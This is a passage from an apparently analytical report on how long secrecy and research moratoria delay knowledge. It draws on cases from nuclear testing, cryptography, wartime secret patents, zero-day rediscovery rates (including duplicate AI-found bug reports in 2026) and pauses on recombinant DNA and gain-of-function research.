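The United States has been less successful at keeping the ability to carry out a test. In 1993 President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to stay ready to conduct one within 24 to 36 months. Staff held exercises, and the test site kept a list of experienced retirees it could call back. In 2021 the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University nevertheless concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, had already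 written that testing "would in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed". This is probably the strongest evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's view, because the government wanted to keep the skill and had the money, but still lost much of it in under thirty years.

### What disarmament would have to dismantle

Ritchie treats the irreversibility of nuclear disarmament as a matter of degree. A state that takes its warheads apart but keeps the components, factories and staff has done the minimum and could rearm quickly. It goes further if it destroys the components and closes the plants, laboratories and test sites. Going as far as possible would also mean limiting or abandoning civil nuclear power, because reactors and enrichment plants preserve materials and skills that a weapons programme could use. That step conflicts with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against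 the spread of nuclear weapons, under which members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

Much also depends on whether factories, workers and funding are all still in place. A factory is of little use without its workforce, and trained workers will not stay long without a budget. Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which production stops but everything needed to restart it remains, and strong decline, in which the materials have been destroyed or the experts have gone. He thinks the American weapons complex was moving from weak towards strong decline in the 1990s. The closure of the Rocky Flats plant, for instance, ended production of one type of warhead, and it was estimated at the time that moving the work elsewhere would take at least 12 years. This is longer than any country in the table took to build its first bomb from nothing. Presumably the estimate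 was based on peacetime budgets and modern safety rules, and a government in a hurry would have been faster.

Several measures taken after the Cold War lengthened the time that rebuilding would take. Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from retired warheads, and the United States bought it as fuel for power stations. American programmes also funded civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists and helped close old plutonium reactors. These programmes also had other aims, chiefly keeping materials and experts away from third countries. Ritchie would add new institutions to oversee the dismantling, and a change in attitudes that made nuclear weapons as shameful as chemical ones. He doesn't say how many years any of this would add.

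He accepts that a state which wanted the bomb back regardless of time, difficulty and cost would probably get it. It would recover some weapons much sooner than others. A simple aircraft bomb would be far easier to rebuild than a compact warhead for a long-range missile, so a society could forget how to make its current weapons and still be able to make something like those of 1945.

Even a delay of a few years could be useful if other governments were watching. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a process without stopping it. They suggest that in a world with open borders and capable intelligence agencies, others might detect an attempt to rebuild before it succeeded, especially if the state had to produce new fissile material.

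## How long does secrecy keep others from making the same discovery?

A government that knows the principle of the atomic bomb still needs years of industrial work to build one, but some capabilities consist almost entirely of an idea. A new encryption method fits on a few pages, and anyone who thinks of it can use it on an ordinary computer, so secrecy protects it only until someone else has the same idea. How long that takes depends on how often people make the same discovery independently, which sociologists have argued about for a century.

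### How common is independent discovery?

According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list in 1922 of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for instance, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once the knowledge it builds on is in place.

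The sociologist of science Robert Merton used the term "multiples" for discoveries that more than one person makes independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he described them as "extraordinarily frequent and typical". As the historian John Hedley Brooke summarises his view, discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining, and usually they would have been multiples too if the others had not stopped work when someone published first. Scientists' anxiety about priority suggests that they expect others to reach the same result. If Merton is right, secrecy should fail fairly quickly, because rivals who never see the result have no reason to stop work.

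Merton and Elinor Barber also measured the gaps between independent discoveries of the same thing in 264 cases. About a fifth of the cases fell within a single year, and about a third were spread over ten years or more. Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* likewise puts most of Ogburn and Thomas's cases within the same decade. These gaps probably understate how long a secret would last. Once a discovery is public, people who would have made it independently fifteen years later no longer can, so many long gaps are never recorded.

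Many of the listed pairs may not be the same discovery. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in 1959 that the dozen or so people credited with discovering the conservation of energy had said quite different things, which looked like one discovery only in hindsight. Michaël Bikard, who searched the medical literature for "paper twins", writes in INSEAD Knowledge that some twins are more alike than others.

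Some inventions that appear to have been made independently may not have been. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, note that historians dispute whether Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray invented the telephone separately. They also studied engineers from rival firms who were developing mobile phone standards, and found that those who had attended the same meeting were up to five times as likely to produce similar inventions afterwards. Secrecy that keeps specialists apart therefore removes one cause of parallel invention.

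A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out every discovery that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that count both kinds. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten was about 2.5 per cent per project. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, which shows when two teams have been working on the same protein. This happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins.

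The figure for patents is far lower. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to whoever invented first, so the patent office had to decide between rival claimants. It issued 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of roughly 0.02 per cent.

Clancy uses the figures for scientific papers as a rediscovery rate. If an unpublished idea has a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of being published by someone else, the chance that nobody publishes it in twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent, and the half-life is 23 to 34 years. The half-life would be longer if a typical project takes two years. But the calculation assumes the same rate for every idea, and Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people can see will be big. A government is more likely to classify one of those than an average journal article.

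Periods when scientists lost contact with one another provide rougher evidence. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent as a share of the total, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year. The Cold War separated scientists for much longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. Isolated groups evidently drift towards different questions as well as repeating each other's discoveries.

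### Three secrets in cryptography

Cryptography offers a more direct test, because in a few cases both the secret and the public dates are known.

The best-known example is public-key cryptography. With an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver must share a secret key before they can communicate. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key that anybody can use to encrypt a message and keeps private a second key needed to decrypt it.

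James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but he couldn't find suitable mathematics for it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found some in November 1973. His cipher relies on the difficulty of working out which two prime numbers someone has multiplied together. In January 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear.

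Outside government, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the public-key principle and the same method of key agreement in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in April 1977 with RSA, which is essentially Cocks's cipher. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until December 1997.

Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences turn up more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to learn about the key.

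By 1974, IBM's designers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers. They were working on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. They strengthened DES against the attack and, after discussions with the National Security Agency, kept the attack secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented the method publicly in 1990. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well and that small changes to the design made DES much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM team, confirmed that they had designed DES to resist the attack. He said that publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers, and so reduced America's lead in cryptography.

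The last case concerns SHA-0, a hash function. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, and it fails if someone can make two files with the same fingerprint. SHA-0 was flawed because an attacker could change a file and then cancel out the effect on the fingerprint with further changes, using much less work than the designers intended.

The US government published SHA-0 as a standard in May 1993. In 1994 it announced a correction that the NSA had requested without explanation. The replacement, SHA-1, added only one small step to the way the data is mixed. In August 1998 two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack on SHA-0 that needed about half a million times less work than trying files at random. The attack didn't work on SHA-1, which suggests that they had found the flaw behind the NSA's request, although the agency has never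 confirmed it.

| Idea | Known in secret | Public | Return time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key principle | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| Cipher based on factoring (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key agreement over an open line | January 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | At least 16 years |
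| Flaw in SHA-0 | Between May 1993 and 1994 | August 1998 | 4 to 5 years |

The figures for public-key cryptography are slightly too long, because the ideas came some time before they were published. In the autumn of 1974, less than five years after Ellis's paper, Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had worked out a way to agree on a key over an open line. The figure for differential cryptanalysis is probably too short, because the NSA apparently knew of the method before IBM did, though it has not said when it learned of it.

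Outsiders had different amounts of help in these cases. Nobody outside the agencies had any hint that public-key cryptography existed. The researchers who attacked SHA-0 had both the old and new versions, and comparing them showed exactly where to look. Anyone studying DES also had the full design, which had been public since 1975, but its defences were much harder to recognise without knowing the attack, and it took fifteen years for somebody to recognise them.

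The number of people working on a problem must also have mattered. Merton warned that when two people make the same discovery, nobody knows how many others tried and failed, or how many it takes to make success likely. Very few people outside government worked on ciphers in the early 1970s. By 1998 the subject was an established academic field with its own conferences. This may help to explain why the flaw in SHA-0 took less time to come out than differential cryptanalysis did, but with so few cases it is impossible to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of a better hint.

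All the return times in the table are much shorter than the 23 to 34 years that the figures for ordinary papers imply. This is partly because these were important ideas, and partly because the table, like any list of return times, leaves out secrets that nobody else has found yet.

### Eleven thousand secret patents

Patents provide a much larger sample, which doesn't depend on anyone having rediscovered the secret. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the roughly 11,200 American patent applications that the government made secret during the Second World War. From July 1940, the patent office could order an applicant not to disclose an invention and could stop processing the application. Reviewers from four agencies looked at sensitive applications, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for a secrecy order. Inventors had no right of appeal and,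 from 1941, faced up to two years in prison if they talked. About one application in 25 became secret, but at the height of the war the share passed 60 per cent in radar and 70 per cent in cryptography. Nearly all the orders ended on 30 November 1945, and most of those that remained covered nuclear energy.

The reviewers picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross instead compares inventions kept secret for longer with those kept secret for less time. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from the spring of 1945 came out within months. He compares how often later patents cite each secret patent and ordinary patents from the same year and technical field, then checks whether the difference changes between the early and late secret patents. Patent examiners list the earlier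 patents that a new one resembles, so citations give a rough count of similar later inventions.

Across the whole sample, the length of secrecy had no detectable effect on whether a patent was cited. But among inventors with no war research contract, secret patents from 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited at least once than those from 1940. Contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may explain why their patents show no such effect.

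This result deserves some caution because it appears in only one part of the sample. It is supported by the lack of a similar pattern among applications that the reviewers considered but left open. The difference also comes mainly from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and fades among later patents. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of inventions. Follow-up work came late or not at all, but the secret inventions themselves were not permanently forgotten.

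Gross tested whether secrecy kept the technology hidden by tracking how often other patents and books used 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Until 1945, writers used the words from secret patents no more than the other words. Their use then jumped and stayed higher for at least ten years. Gross concludes that the secrecy policy was fairly effective.

The test shows that Americans published little about these subjects during the war. It is weaker evidence of whether anybody else had the inventions. In a shorter summary of the work, Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples of the words. But Alexander Fleming had named penicillin in a 1929 paper, physicists had published the discovery of fission in early 1939, and Germany had developed its own radar before the war. A German engineer could have built a very similar device without the word "radar"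 appearing in an American book.

### Secrecy orders since 1951

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the wartime system permanent and gave inventors a right of appeal. Secrecy orders under the act last a year, but the government can renew them indefinitely. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under such an order, for an average of 4.1 years.

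Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the study counts citations to the older patents that the secret one built on. It compares 505 of these with 1,244 similar patents that an ordinary, published patent had built on. The two groups had received the same number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order. If the secrecy made no difference, they should have gone on receiving the same number.

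When the secrecy lasted three years or more, the older patents received 41 per cent fewer new citations while it was in force, measured against the sample average. The shortfall was 45 per cent when counted up to five years after publication, so the lost inventions had not been made up by then. Another statistical model gives smaller figures, 29 and 33 per cent. Secrecy orders of under a year, which were too short to delay publication, had no effect.

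The study was designed to measure the value of disclosure, but it also bears on rediscovery. If outsiders had soon made the secret inventions independently and published them, later inventors could have built on that work and the shortfall would have been small. The size of the shortfall suggests that, for most of these inventions, no outsider did so for several years. This fits the low rates of independent discovery that Clancy reports for patents.

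The fall in citations was larger among firms that were not defence contractors, which is evidence against the objection that inventors in sensitive fields kept working but stopped applying for patents. Contractors knew about secrecy orders, so they would have had the most reason to stop applying. The study can cover only orders the government later lifted. Gross (2019), in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, an earlier version of the wartime study, reports that 5,792 orders were in effect in 2018. Two wartime applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000, and it is not known whether anyone else made the same inventions in the meantime.

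### Who paid for the delay?

This evidence suggests that secrecy works for a time. In cryptography it held for three to sixteen years, and patent secrecy usually lasted as long as the government wanted. Much of the burden fell on people who had no part in the decision.

Firms that had a large share of their applications made secret during the war were less likely to patent in the same field afterwards, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and for those without war contracts. The affected firms may have relied more on trade secrets, but Gross thinks it more likely that they cut back on research, because large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets, yet their patenting changed less. Customers lost out too. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for terms from wartime patents, and almost none of the terms from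 secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference between secret and other patents had gone.

The total harm to invention is uncertain, but it may have been limited, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. A later change in the law suggests that faster disclosure can help. In 1999 Congress required the patent office to publish most applications after 18 months, although 26 Nobel laureates had warned that this would stifle invention. Research described by CEPR, a network of economists, found that patenting and research spending rose instead.

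Some of the secrecy was also unnecessary. The wartime reviewers could lift an order if the enemy already had comparable technology, but all four agencies had to agree, and this could take up to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that their natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the order in place.

In cryptography, keeping an attack secret left other people's ciphers exposed to it. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and differential cryptanalysis broke it easily. This was an advantage for the NSA, which reads foreign communications, because anyone who relied on the cipher had no way of knowing about the weakness.

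GCHQ gained much less from its secret lead of nearly seven years in public-key cryptography. It seems to have made little use of the lead, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. Secrecy also limited the number of people who could work on the problem. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's principle to a working cipher, although Cocks is said to have solved the problem within a day of hearing about it. After Diffie and Hellman published the same principle, outsiders found a working cipher in five months.

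## How often are secret software flaws found again?

Software flaws provide better data on rediscovery than cryptography, which offers too few secrets to calculate a rate, or the patent studies, which had to infer rediscovery from citations. A large program contains many mistakes that an intruder could use, and some people who find one sell it or keep it for spying instead of telling the program's maker. A flaw with no public fix is called a zero-day, after the number of days the maker has known about it. One group may hold hundreds of these. When someone else reports one, the maker usually publishes a dated notice, so researchers can compare the dates of the secret and public discoveries.

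Governments have reason to care how often secret flaws are found again, because a flaw they keep for spying also leaves their own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. Two American studies tried to measure that risk in 2017, and their results seemed to conflict.

### One group's stockpile

The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used records of 207 exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of one or more flaws. The records covered 2002 to 2016 and came from an anonymous group, called BUSBY in the study. Governments use many of the group's products. By March 2016, outsiders had found and published flaws behind 75 of the exploits, and BUSBY had published another eight itself. As far as anyone knew, 79 were still secret. In 21 cases the software's maker had accidentally removed the flaw while rewriting the program, and the status of the other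 24 was uncertain.

To get a yearly rate, Ablon and Bogart assumed that the owner of a stockpile checks it once a year and removes any flaws that have become public. In the median year, outsiders had found about 5.7 per cent of the stock. The median for 90-day periods was 0.87 per cent, and the figure for all 14 years together was about 40 per cent. Because the share rises with the length of the period, a figure quoted without its period can make rediscovery look rarer or more common than it is.

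If outsiders find 5.7 per cent of flaws a year, the half-life is 0.693 / 0.0587, or about 12 years. But the average life of an exploit in the same study is 6.9 years. These figures can't both come from one constant rate, because a half-life of 12 years implies an average life of about 17 years. For the average life to be 6.9 years, outsiders would have to find about 13.5 per cent a year.

The two figures differ partly because they cover different exploits. The yearly rate includes exploits whose flaws had disappeared by accident or whose status was uncertain. The average life comes from only 127 exploits, each with a known discovery date and either still secret or found by outsiders. Outsiders had found about half of these. The yearly rate is also a median, and the number of discoveries varied widely from year to year. A few years with many discoveries shorten the average life considerably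 but hardly affect the median.

The 6.9 years is an estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. Many of the exploits were still secret when the records ended, so Ablon and Bogart extrapolated by assuming a constant rate of discovery, which fit their data fairly well. Outsiders had found a quarter of the exploits after 1.5 years, half after 5.1 and three-quarters after 9.5. That is roughly 17 per cent of the remaining secret exploits a year at first, then 11 and then 14, so old secrets were not much safer than newer ones. These survival figures are a better guide than the 12-year half-life for someone who has just found a flaw and wants to know how long it will stay secret.

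### Doubts about the sample

Nobody outside the study can check the data, because RAND published only summaries and did not name the source. BUSBY may also have preferred to find that secrets last a long time, since that is good for a business that sells them. The data left out another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share. These were mostly recent and presumably still secret, so their absence probably makes secrets look shorter-lived than they were.

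Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points to a more basic problem with Ablon and Bogart's study. It measures how often flaws become public, but critics of stockpiling worry more about a rival agency finding the same flaw and keeping it secret. Ablon and Bogart had no data on any rival's stockpile, so they used public discoveries as a substitute, which they admit rests on a weak assumption. The error could go in either direction, since rival agencies might use similar methods and find the same flaws, or might have different targets and search different software.

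Some people in the trade thought the 6.9-year estimate was far too high. Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sells zero-days, told Motherboard that the average was closer to one year and the maximum was three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). RAND's data give him a little support, since seven of the nine exploits BUSBY had bought from outsiders became public after an average of 1.4 years.

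### Flaws that two people reported

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, that people had reported to the makers of four products. Overall, 12.7 per cent had a second report from an independent source.

| Product | Period | Flaws | Share reported more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
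| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |

The OpenSSL figure is almost certainly too low. In 2014, within days of each other, a Google researcher and a Finnish company independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in OpenSSL for years, but the project's records credit only the Google researcher. The first version of the study overstated the Chrome figure because it counted some cases in which Google's automatic testing system had reported the same flaw twice. Corrections lowered the figures for both browsers by about three percentage points.

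Android had 287 serious flaws on record in 2016. Other people would have found 17 of them at one study's rate of 6 per cent, and 63 at the other study's rate of 21.9 per cent.

Much of the gap comes from the kinds of flaw each study covered. BUSBY's specialists kept flaws that were good enough to build a working tool on. Herr and colleagues' count includes flaws that widely available testing programs can find. How hard a flaw is to find probably matters too. Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 per cent of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 per cent in the next two grades of severity.

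The time periods also differ. Once a maker publishes a fix, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it came before the fix. Some open-source projects may publish a fix in as little as a week. The 12.7 per cent is therefore not a yearly rate, although they compare their figures with RAND's. In Chrome, 6.9 per cent of flaws were reported again within a month. At that pace, more than half would be reported again within a year, but the pace would probably slow. When two people find the same flaw within weeks of each other, the same thing has often led them both to it, such as a new feature or testing tool.

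The studies also define a match differently. RAND counted one only when an outsider found the flaw and made it public, while Herr and colleagues required two parties to report it to the maker. Neither study can count flaws that criminals or spies found and kept secret, so both probably understate how often somebody else knows about a flaw. Rare evidence from a real agency came when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. Of five serious flaws in the leak, one had already been found by someone else and fixed. Herr and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since nobody knows what share of the agency's stockpile leaked.

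### Duplicate reports in 2026

Both studies date from before AI models could find serious flaws. By the spring of 2026 many people were using models for this, and volunteers who maintain open-source software were getting reports of the same flaw from several strangers at once. Stanley (2026) raised the problem on a public mailing list on 28 April, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He handles security reports for several large projects, which keep a flaw private for up to 90 days (an embargo) while they prepare a fix.

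Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, replied that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. Greg KH (2026), a maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, said that duplicates were arriving within the few days it took to get a fix accepted. In the Android data from 2015–16, only 20 of the 77 repeated flaws had their second report in the same month as the first. The comparison is imperfect because a project that fixes flaws in days can receive only the quick duplicates.

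Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, gave the only estimate of how common duplicates were, writing that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once. That is a higher share than for any of the four products in the 2017 study, but it is his impression, not a count. It also covers bugs of every severity, and Bugcrowd's figures for its second and third severity grades were already above a quarter in 2017. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the share of duplicates has risen much. How quickly duplicates arrive is better evidence of a change.

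The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a similar experience. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), security reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years. About 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. Duplicate reports had become so detailed that the post takes them as a sign of AI use, but it gives no count of them. More reports would produce more duplicates even if each searcher were no more likely than before to find a particular flaw.

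Nobody appears to have published a measured rediscovery rate for 2026, but laboratory tests help to explain the duplicates. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), researchers ran each model five times on the same code. Of the known flaws the models found, 85 per cent turned up in all five runs, compared with only 14 per cent of their other reports. About half of those other reports appeared just once. If a popular model finds a flaw easily, many of its users will probably find it too.

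It is harder to predict whether more difficult flaws will be found again. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether less advanced models could find flaws that an AI system had already found in real software. Running each model four times instead of once found 12 to 20 more flaws per model, and combining models found still more because they missed different flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), the best of three models found two of six flaws linked to a model that Anthropic had withheld. Both tests gave the models the right files to search, which real searchers would first have to identify.

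Some accounts from 2026 suggest that duplicates are rare. ROI AI (2026), an AI security company, wrote that it had seen "little evidence" of them. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If a quarter of reports repeated an earlier one, as Samba's figure of a third roughly implies, twelve reports would include no duplicates only about 3 per cent of the time. So either that project had fewer duplicates than Samba or its maintainers had not yet checked.

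VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* (2026) examined a larger set of flaws, the public ledger of those Anthropic had found with its own models. Only two of the 2,736 entries were marked as duplicates. But 2,096 entries were reports with no confirmed fix, and some maintainers may not have compared them with other reports. Anthropic was also using a model that most other searchers did not have, so fewer of them would have found the same flaws.

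The way people use a model also affects which flaws it finds. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had 45 AI agents look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents that shared a forum and divided up the work found surprisingly few of the same flaws as agents that worked separately.

### Should maintainers treat AI-found flaws as public?

The tests suggest that anyone could find the easy flaws that a researcher finds with AI, but that this is much less true of the rest. Stanley was tempted to assume it was true of all such flaws, and to stop keeping reports of them private. Jacob Bachmeyer, another participant in the discussion, agreed, arguing that a model will give similar answers to people who ask similar questions.

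The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page tells people who found a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers find such bugs at about the same time, "often on the same day". It also asks them not to publish the code that triggers the bug. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complaining of "enormous duplication". In Tom's Hardware's report on the Linux security mailing list, he calls private handling of these bugs a waste of time. People who report to a private list can't see what others have sent, so maintainers spend hours sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes that already exist. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, listed maintainers of three other widely used programs who seemed to agree.

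ROI AI called the policy absurd, arguing that publishing a report puts maintainers under time pressure and reveals the flaw to attackers who did not know about it. Bagnall objected that AI also makes it easier to work out an attack from a published fix, so it matters more than before that all users get the fix at the same time, which requires some private coordination.

The dispute depends on whether attackers are finding the same flaws as honest researchers, and there is little evidence on this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports a VulnCheck analysis covering the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for other flaws. Attackers evidently weren't using most of these flaws, but they may have known about some they didn't use, and they may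 have begun exploiting some of the 14 only after those flaws became public.

An embargo protects users only from attackers who have not found the flaw themselves. When other people using ordinary tools independently report the same flaw within days, a 90-day embargo probably adds little protection after the first week or two. The case for secrecy is stronger when finding the flaw took unusual effort or an AI model that few people have.

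## Have research moratoria delayed the methods they covered?

An embargo keeps one software flaw private for days or weeks. A research moratorium is a more ambitious kind of suppression because it is a request for everyone who could use a method to stop, often after the method has been published. Nobody has to rediscover the method afterwards, but the moratorium may delay its use and any further results that use would have produced.

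A moratorium can last longer than the delay it causes. Researchers may stop and later resume where they left off, which delays the work. People outside the agreement may do the work instead, in which case it may not be late at all. Or the researchers may turn to other subjects and abandon the work for good.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that it might turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed some of his own experiments, gathered seven scientists in April 1974 to decide what to do. That July they published an open letter asking colleagues to hold off on two kinds of experiment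 until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes these as experiments involving animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's history, they all complied. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes the pause as worldwide. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, almost a third of them from abroad, met at Asilomar in California, and most agreed that the work could go ahead under strict safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in America, issued the rules in July 1976. No federal law followed, so NIH relied on scientists' sense of duty and on its power to withhold grants. The full pause lasted seven months, and researchers waited two years for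 final rules.

The best-known breach came in 1977, after NIH rules had replaced the moratorium. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used material that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because it couldn't get the required level of containment at home. Genentech, a new company, became the first to make human insulin that year by using synthetic DNA, which was exempt from the restriction on human genes.

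According to the National Library of Medicine's history, the moratorium slowed progress only "briefly", and the commercial record supports this. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and one of the inventors helped found Genentech in 1976. The rules lasted much longer, and NIH was still using a version of them in August 2026, when it proposed a replacement in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

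### Two pauses in virus research

By December 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had each produced a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. That month an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that others would need to repeat the work. In March 2012, after both groups revised their papers, the board withdrew its objection, though its members disagreed about one of the papers. Both had appeared in full by the end of June, so the dispute delayed them by about half a year.

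While that argument went on, 40 flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop trying to make the virus spread easily among mammals. Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* reports that they wanted time to explain the work to the public and to let governments review their policies. They planned to stop for 60 days, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, but waited until 23 January 2013. Fouchier said that all 40 then signed the letter restarting the work (MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*). No researcher is known to have broken the moratorium. Those who depended on US funding had to wait longer because the US government had not finished its own rules (WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research*, 2013).

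The US government imposed the next pause itself on 17 October 2014, when it stopped funding certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which alter what a disease agent can do (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It applied only to federal money, so private laboratories and other countries could continue. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 18 affected projects and contracts, 7 of which later received exemptions.

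Officials also had some freedom to decide what the pause covered. An informal NIH committee advised on which proposals counted as gain-of-function, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of such research. Critics argue that neither the pause nor later policies restricted the most dangerous experiments (Reason, 2025).

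NIH lifted the pause on gain-of-function research in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review procedure (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). Reviewers considered only four projects under this procedure before a new policy replaced it. Researchers on two of the four had won funding in 2013 and had to spend it on other research once the pause began (*Research Reviews*, from ASPR, the department's preparedness office). The pause interrupted both projects for more than three years.

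### American rules on pathogens since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. NIH told grant holders in June that it would end such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the US rules, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis.

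Permanent rules followed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making a disease agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the research could seriously harm society. Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens, but this one covers any biological agent. Offenders can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. The ban still does not cover privately funded work, and according to the policy, stopping all of it would take an act of Congress. Purely computational research is also mostly exempt.

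NIH said in a 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that the flagged projects would stay paused until it issued its own requirements. The policy sets a deadline for this guidance of 120 days in one place and 180 in another, which means mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH does not appear to have published the guidance by early December, almost 18 months after the suspensions began. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively (Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

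### Edited and cloned babies

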